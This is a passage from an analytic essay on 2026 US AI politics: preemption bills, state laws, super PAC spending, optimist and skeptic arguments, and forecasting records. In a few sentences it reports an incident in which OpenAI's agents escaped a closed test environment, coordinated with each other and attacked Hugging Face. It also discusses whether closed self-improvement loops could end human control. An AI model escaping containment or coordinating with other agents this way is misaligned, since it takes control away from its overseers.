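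Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites one that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to school shootings. He says the groups bet on getting a better deal by waiting and on keeping the alliance that had beaten the moratorium. Most of the alliance's other members would never have accepted preemption in exchange for rules about advanced AI.

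In a letter that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states also objected, warning that companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. It would stop states from adding obligations for those developers on risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting.

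After the November election, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption" in a new outline of the bill. Federal law would set a minimum, and stricter state laws would survive. Suppose the federal law gave a company 15 days to report a safety incident. The July version would stop a state from adding its own deadline, while the November version would let a state require a report within 3 days but override a state law that allowed 30.

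| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year freeze | Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and loss of some broadband funds | Signed, but repeals no state law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on many laws about AI development | Sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
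| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state obligations on three subjects | Trahan is rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | Full text not yet public |

So far, the terms have moved in the safety groups' favor, as the groups predicted. Their strategy may be only part of the reason, because the Democrats' victory in November would have strengthened Trahan's position anyway. Waiting also has a downside, since the federal safety rules in the June draft protect nobody until Congress passes them. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. According to that report, the new version also requires disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

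The industry has less to gain from a floor, which would leave companies facing different rules in different states. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the time.

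### What the states and towns decided

States passed AI laws while Congress argued. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Optimists won some of the largest disputes in 2026 and lost others.

In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

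In Utah, the White House was able to stop a Republican legislator's AI bill, but its opposition did not end his political career. Doug Fiefia's bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which never passed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

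Local voters were much more one-sided. On November 3 they voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Larger counts give similar results. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites 47 measures, with 44 decided against data centers, one in favor and two still undecided. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta.

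The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people where a large data center was already under construction. The mayor and local businesses urged voters to reject a measure that would have slowed such projects, and about three-quarters did. According to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, one councilman feared that the developer would take its project and its taxes elsewhere if the measure passed.

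These local powers are limited. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts that Ohio projects that already have permits will go ahead largely as planned. A company that loses one site can look for another, and no town can decide what a company trains elsewhere. Governors can do more. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data center projects.

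### Who spent what on the midterms

Leading the Future, the tech right's main super PAC network, wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The rival Public First network supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both networks have one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two populist groups, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focused on defeating candidates they considered too close to the industry.

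By Gage's count, Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit connected to the Public First network, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its money on elections. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes this secrecy in a movement that demands transparency from AI companies.

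Spending totals depend on what people count. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its tracker uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) data on spending for or against federal candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives much higher figures, including one for Public First that comes from the group itself.

| Count | Tech right | Safety and populist groups | Total |
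|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer tracker, to November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | $72.3 million |
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) | More than $63 million (Public First alone, by its own count) | More than $117 million |
| Molly White's tracker, 68 House and Senate seats | Not separated | Not separated | $79 million |

Part of the difference comes from state races, including more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. The higher figures may also include staff, general advertising and other costs that the tracker leaves out. The tracker's totals, which run to November 6, are provisional because the super PACs' post-election reports to the FEC were not due until December 3. Still, both counts that separate the sides show the tech right spending less.

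That is a surprising result for a group with so much money, but its leaders also gave heavily outside the AI networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the contributions of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million and those of the Brockmans at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. If those figures include the $75 million these donors gave Leading the Future, the other $91 million went elsewhere, which is more than the tracker recorded for all AI-focused super PACs. Donors who give that much can expect access to Republican officials even if Leading the Future never wins a close race.

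### What the results show

The two largest networks backed candidates, while the populist groups mainly opposed them. The results below come from NDTV Profit and Gage.

| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 48 backed for Congress | 41 won |
| Public First | 17 backed for Congress | 10 won |
| Tomorrow Together | 6 opposed | All 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | 5 opposed in the general election | All 5 lost |
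| Alliance for a Better Future (pro-AI) | 3 Senate Republicans backed | All 3 lost |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent, compared with Public First's 59 percent, partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can raise a network's success rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive general elections that Gage lists. Its largest loss was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million to help Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South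 Carolina* (Stan, 2026), although Gage found only $3.2 million of it in FEC records.

The populists' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, was on both groups' lists, so their 11 victories involved 10 candidates, nine of them Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

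Party explains the results better than AI money does. Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First backed, not counting those in safe seats, whom she does not list. All five Democrats won, but the only one of the eight Republicans to win was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Public First's Democrats and Republicans had the same funders and a similar message on AI, but most of its Republicans lost. A swing toward the Democrats could explain every defeat among the populists' targets except that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

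To isolate the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare similar candidates who did and did not receive it. If Republicans with industry support did 10 points worse than in the previous election, and similar Republicans without it did 9 points worse, the support might account for the extra point. Even that comparison could mislead because donors choose whom to help, and a super PAC that rushes money to a struggling candidate will look as if it caused the defeat. Anger about AI was also part of the Democratic wave, so subtracting the whole national swing would also remove some of the effect of AI as an issue.

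Primaries avoid the problem of a national swing between parties, and the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on them. But the most expensive primary, which Bores lost, did not give voters a clear choice on AI because the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First may have made a difference in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, so their money had little chance of deciding which party controlled Congress.

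### What election money and lobbying buy

Super PACs try to change who holds office or frighten current officeholders, while lobbyists try to influence an official's next decision. A lobbyist may need to convince only one person, as Huang did on chip exports, whereas Leading the Future's allies had to sway the whole state of South Carolina. Officials can also refuse lobbyists, as Lamont did when CCIA asked him for a veto.

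Election spending also does not guarantee that candidates will support their funders' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's election for governor, but he supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails. Backing such candidates may get a network a meeting, but the network still needs lobbyists to explain what it wants.

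A network can gain more from races it stays out of than from those it enters, if legislators elsewhere keep quiet for fear of being targeted next. White thinks much of the crypto industry's influence in Congress came from that fear, and that the industry's losses have weakened it. The threat can also provoke opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began donating to AI safety candidates because he did not want a rich and ruthless group to silence them. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

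Money spent on access to lawmakers is most useful for blocking legislation. A bill needs both chambers and usually the president, so its opponents have several chances to stop or weaken it. Safety groups used this advantage against preemption in 2025 and 2026, but they will find it harder to pass rules of their own because their opponents will then have the advantage.

### Who decides inside the companies

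Employees can sometimes overrule their employers on politics. Brockman planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but withdrew, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted over the network's campaigning. Researchers at AI companies have also paid for safety campaigns that their employers might not have chosen. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Advocates may therefore gain more by persuading a laboratory's staff than its founder.

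But stopping a donation is much easier than stopping the development of a model. Executives and boards still decide whether to train a more powerful system. No comprehensive federal law governs that decision, and state transparency laws mostly cover what companies must disclose about it. A chief executive who became convinced of the danger could act sooner than any legislature, at least until competitors or investors objected. This is the best evidence for persuading optimists first, but it applies to perhaps a few dozen people.

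Even a board's decision is not always final. Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. The directors reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to do so. The White House has more influence over a large AI company than its formal powers suggest, but here it used that influence to protect an executive, not to make AI safer.

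### Who can pass a law and who can only block one

In January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. The table shows how many Republicans a safety bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
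| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Trump accepts a bill, the hardest votes for advocates to get will be those of four Republican senators. Advocates are more likely to find these votes among populists such as Hawley, who already wants advanced AI tested before release, than among allies of the tech right. If Trump opposes the bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and 31 House members to override his veto, and the people who advise him on AI become much more important. Optimists can therefore lose an election and still prevent a federal safety law, as long as they keep the president's support.

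They can no longer expect to pass preemption on their own terms, because a Democratic House can block it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has reminded safety groups that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, but a law overriding the states would need 60 votes too.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders want to keep the issue in their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties belong to a new caucus on AI safety and innovation and plan to help write bills. Until one of those bills passes, states can keep making rules and companies can keep deciding what to build.

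## How well each side reasons

Some advocates rank optimists and skeptics by how well they reason, which is separate from how much power they have over AI policy. Neither side reasons better on every subject. By late 2026 skeptics had been mostly right that AI would change work slowly, but less accurate about how quickly its abilities would grow. Optimists had sound objections to some proposed rules, but much of their case that AI is safe depended on comparing it with earlier technologies.

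### What the optimists argue

In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology" and dismissed the fear of killer software as something from the movies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the manifesto he published that October as claiming that AI can save lives "if we let it". The argument that delay kills rests on this premise.

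He also appealed to history. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he said that every new technology brings out Luddites and starts a moral panic. His argument is that people have often predicted that a new technology would ruin the world and have been wrong, so the people who now predict that AI will ruin it are probably wrong too.

Technology has improved nearly every measure of human health over the past 300 years, which is a fair reason to begin with a low estimate of the danger from AI. But while technology benefited the people who had it, it often harmed those who had less of it, such as colonized peoples and the animals whose habitats humans took. If AI becomes more capable than people, humanity may be in the position of the animals. Past false alarms about extinction are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, since nobody would be alive to record a true one.

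Some optimists accept that AI is already very capable. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Kaplan still calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people got from science fiction, and thinks it about as likely as a landing by hostile aliens. But an idea from science fiction can still be true, and superintelligence, unlike an alien landing, is something companies are trying to bring about.

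Mounk asked him about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and coordinated with each other. The attack is also a problem for Andreessen's claim about control, because people owned those agents but for a time did not control them. One contained incident is far from extinction, but it means optimists have to argue that people will stay in control of AI rather than assume it.

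Competition with China is central to the tech right's current position, as NPR described it in September 2026. The argument is that American rules on AI could give China the lead. Its premises are that the country that leads in AI will have a large advantage over its rivals, that China is close behind and will not slow down, and that American rules would slow only American companies.

The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, says that Chinese models have consistently stayed only a few months behind the best American ones. A two-year pause that only the United States observed would therefore use up the whole lead, but a three-week safety test would not. The column also says that a permanent lead is unlikely for any developer, since rivals can discover the same techniques and hire each other's staff. If that is right, losing the lead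 for a while would matter less than the first premise suggests.

The Trump administration has not acted as if it fully believed the argument. It wants American dominance in AI, yet it approved Nvidia's chip sales to China, which would probably help Chinese developers more than an American audit requirement would. This inconsistency does not refute the argument, but advocates can point it out to officials who cite China as a reason to reject every rule. They can also ask, as Grace does, whether the winner would control the AI it had built.

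### What the skeptics argue

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticized language models for years. In *Review of past predictions*, he says they have persistent weaknesses in reasoning, factual accuracy and combining familiar parts into new wholes. He also argues that making the models larger brings diminishing returns, and concludes that larger language models alone will not produce AGI.

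Results from 2026 have weakened the first premise. According to Mint, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics. Even if some contain errors, a system that can prove new theorems can do some kinds of reasoning very well. The conclusion is also narrower than many readers assume, because Marcus expects AI to overcome these weaknesses someday. He and safety advocates disagree mainly about when that will happen and which methods will achieve it.

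Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. METR, which tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. That is impressive, but most employers would not keep a worker who failed half of such tasks. The table shows what different success rates would mean if each attempt were independent.

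| Success rate per task | Chance of completing five tasks in a row | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Skeptics who say that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous overlook that unreliability limits AI's usefulness more than it limits the harm AI can do. A business that needs every step to work will get little from a system that succeeds half the time, but a hacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The difference holds even though repeated attempts are not fully independent, since a model may fail for the same reason each time.

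Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument, which does not depend on models staying weak. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from people's decisions to adopt them, and argues that each stage can move only so fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the argument, saying that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that deployment depends on habits, laws and institutions that a better model cannot change by itself. They conclude that AI will transform society slowly and that people will have many chances to shape the result.

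AI skeptics have good evidence that the economy is slow to adopt AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Institutions can also resist improvement for decades. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology.

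Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing about safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a company's own tests, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent a route to the internet is a kind of deployment. But a company can do this before habits or laws change, so slow adoption does not protect against it. Mint's column likewise describes laboratories using unreleased models for their own research while most businesses lag behind.

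Narayanan and Kapoor treat the economy and safety as separate subjects, and say that a reader can accept their arguments about one without accepting those about the other. On safety, they argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. An executive who has seen how slowly her company adopts software has good reason to believe the economic arguments, but her experience gives her little evidence about the safety ones.

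They differ most from safety advocates over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. They think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. In September 2026 Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart that showed AI doing more of the company's research. He argued that even if AI automated every task that people can specify, people would still do essential work between those tasks and so stay in control. But he thought that a fully closed loop, with no human work left in it, could end that control, and that regulators should target such a loop instead of limiting computing power.

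A safety advocate could support that policy without settling whether superintelligence is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the name "AI skeptics", and say only Silicon Valley would consider their view skeptical. Some harsher critics dislike their position too. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects the word "normal".

### What a speaker's motives can prove

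Each side also argues that someone profits from the warnings. Andreessen used terms from American Prohibition to divide supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who make money from the rules. He called the Baptists naive and the Bootleggers cynical, and said that the Bootleggers win.

He argues that large companies can afford the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, and therefore gain when it drives competitors away. This is a good reason to read a bill closely, because a licensing system that only the largest laboratories could afford would protect them. But it does not justify rejecting every rule, since some bills, such as the FRONTIER Act, would spare small developers.

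The largest companies have also not acted as a single group of Bootleggers. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favor of regulation, which fits the charge, but OpenAI's president and Andreessen both helped pay for the campaign against it. As an investor in AI companies, Andreessen has as much reason to oppose rules as any Bootlegger has to support them.

Skeptics make a similar charge when they call extinction warnings marketing. They reason that AI companies profit when people think their products are powerful, and that a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

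A warning from someone with a vested interest should carry less weight, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is very dangerous. If executives would warn about it whether or not it was, she learns nothing from their warnings and her estimate should stay at 10 percent. If they are one and a half times as likely to warn when AI is very dangerous, her estimate should rise to about 14 percent. It should fall only if they are more likely to warn when AI is safe.

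Skeptics have good reason to distrust some announcements. In late 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have used the company's chatbot, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the proof. Advocates who cite claims like this before anyone has checked them make it easier to believe the charge that they are marketing.

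### The record of forecasts

Predictions with set dates test each side more fairly than a list of its worst arguments does. Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

That is a good score, but Marcus graded himself, and many of his predictions were safe. One critic of his 2024 list suggested reversing each prediction and asking which version better described the year. Reversing a prediction also shows how risky it was. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits over AI would continue, and hardly anyone expected them to stop. He deserves more credit for predicting that AGI would not arrive in 2025, because Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025.

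Marcus admits he was "flat out wrong" about investors. He had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but it did, at a valuation of more than $150 billion. The table includes other forecasts by people with different views of AI.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals should stop training radiologists | Wrong, and he withdrew it |
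| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Marc Benioff of Salesforce, early 2025 | AI agents will soon bring a "digital labor revolution" | Did not happen in 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Too early |
| Marcus, for 2026 | AI will be an issue in the midterm elections | Right |

Amodei's forecast of what AI could do was too early, and other people were wrong about what would follow once AI could do it. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that the forecast had not come true by September 2025. A year later, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams. But those companies still needed software engineers, who were releasing products only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off.

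Other forecasts about work failed for similar reasons. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 percent more radiologists since Hinton's prediction. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a menu on a real estate website. Agents have improved since then, so his example is better evidence about the forecasts for 2025 than about what AI can do now.

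These failures favor the skeptics on the speed of economic change. They don't show that AI will never replace many workers, since a forecast can be wrong for ten years and then come true. Skeptics have also raised false alarms. In 2022 Marcus warned about AI-generated misinformation, and he later wrote that it had spread widely but had done less harm than he feared.

### A contest between people and machines

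Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict from the available information. They expect faster calculation to help computers much less in forecasting than it does in chess.

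Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think human forecasting has reached its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes mostly from tools and training, which keep improving.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested this by comparing a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the human team won.

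| Season | AI team's average score per question | Were the people significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94 percent of the time. Other results point the same way. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time in September 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim about superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected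 that the institute had compared the latest AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still held in December 2026, but only just. Their theory implies that AI will level off at about the standard of the best human teams. If AI pulls clearly ahead over the next few seasons, they will have underestimated how much room there was for improvement.

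Their other prediction was that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction is harder to test because the judges would first have to agree on what a person's interests were.

### How safety advocates' forecasts have done

Kokotajlo has one of the best forecasting records among safety advocates. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of AI's future, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". They add that its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. Forecasts of extinction depend both on what AI can do and on how companies and governments respond, so a good record on technology supports only part of such a forecast.

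In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) made their worries easier to test by attaching probabilities and dates. They gave a 90 percent chance that by March 2027, AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people at least eight hours. By METR's estimates, agents reached that level about a year early. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they cannot show exactly how much the best models have improved since.

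Ren and Khoja also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. Whether this has happened depends on how one reads the question. In the summer contest, the best AI program finished ahead of six of the ten professionals, but the AI team did not beat the human team.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

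| Ren and Khoja's forecast | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Outperforming most trained forecasters, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The first forecast came true, so their average Brier score is 0.085 if the second counts as true and 0.185 if it does not. Either score is better than they would have got by always saying 50 percent, but two questions are far too few to establish skill. Their most important forecasts, including one about whether historians will think humanity faced a serious risk of catastrophe, will not be resolved for decades.

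The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is good evidence against experts who expect slow progress, but much weaker evidence about extinction, since AI could improve quickly and remain under control. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Advocates can partly answer them by defending measures that would make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as outside audits.

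### Being right, arguing carefully and changing one's mind

People can argue well and still be wrong or hard to persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor argue carefully, but they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about their whole view and not just a detail. They also say that a new breakthrough in AI should not make readers doubt them, because they never predicted that progress would stop. This is consistent, but it means that an advocate will not persuade them by showing them another impressive model. Evidence that AI was overcoming legal or institutional obstacles would be more relevant.

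Robert de Neufville changed his mind when the results changed. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but that AI is now close to the best humans. He also discloses that he has been working with an AI forecasting company, so a suspicious reader could attribute his change of mind to his interests. The Metaculus scores are a better reason to believe him than anything about his motives.

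People can also be easy to persuade because they reason badly. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed more interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025, and found this strange, since one product is weak evidence about AI's long-term course. Someone who becomes a skeptic because of one weak release may change their mind after the next strong one, so an advocate who wins them over quickly could lose them just as quickly.

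In the formula for comparing audiences, the quality of an audience's reasoning matters only insofar as it affects how likely they are to change their minds and what they do afterward. A weak argument may still deserve an answer if powerful people believe it. If an official blocks a testing rule because he thinks a three-week delay will let China dominate the world, his mistake affects policy more than a professor's subtler one. The answer may also reach undecided legislators who have heard the official's argument.

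### Bias in judging opponents

Safety advocates who rank other people's reasoning have taken a side in the dispute they are judging. Their own premises seem obvious to them, so an argument from different premises can look careless. Narayanan and Kapoor say that two worldviews can contradict each other even though each seems almost true by definition to the people who hold it. They thought Alexander had talked past their argument in his reply for this reason, and they expected to talk past his if they answered in detail.

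Advocates also attribute their opponents' beliefs to motives, as the skeptics and Andreessen do. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She includes herself among those people, and she also argues against the essay on its merits. Others have addressed only motives. When effective altruists discussed whether to answer e/acc, some called its members cowardly and defended psychoanalyzing the movement because they thought it was based on mood instead of argument. They were judging optimists largely by a group known for provoking people online.

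An advocate can reduce this bias by answering the best version of an argument, stated in a form its author would accept, and by writing down beforehand which results would count against each side. Someone outside the dispute should then judge the results. Narayanan and Kapoor have joined several attempts to agree on such tests with people who expect superintelligence, and have debated the *AI 2027* team in person. They found moderated conversations more useful than exchanging essays, partly because each side could ask stupid questions and edit the conversation before anyone else saw it.

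## How far each side can be persuaded

Argument alone has persuaded few people who already had a considered view of AI risk. Newcomers are easier to persuade, at least for an evening, and in 2026 events seem to have persuaded several people whom years of argument had not. The best direct evidence comes from forecasters who recorded their probabilities before and after long discussions with people who disagreed.

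### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Eleven participants were skeptics of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and all eleven had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

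The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports on a project in which skeptics and concerned participants tried to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. They argued on a private forum and held a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks, where they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

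Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project's full report, give these estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, of which the skeptics accounted for only 0.02. It is doubtful that the skeptics became more worried at all, since their median rose but their mean fell. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to fix a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

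The skeptics' arguments explain little of the fall in the concerned group's risk estimates. Three of the six said that governments and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4 came out better than they had expected. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survived. The sixth gave no reason.

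Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so their limited movement did not come from a failure to understand the case for AI risk, which advocates often suspect in their opponents. Such limited movement is also common when scientists try the same method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

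### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each forecaster estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give two invented examples of cruxes about as informative as the project's better ones.

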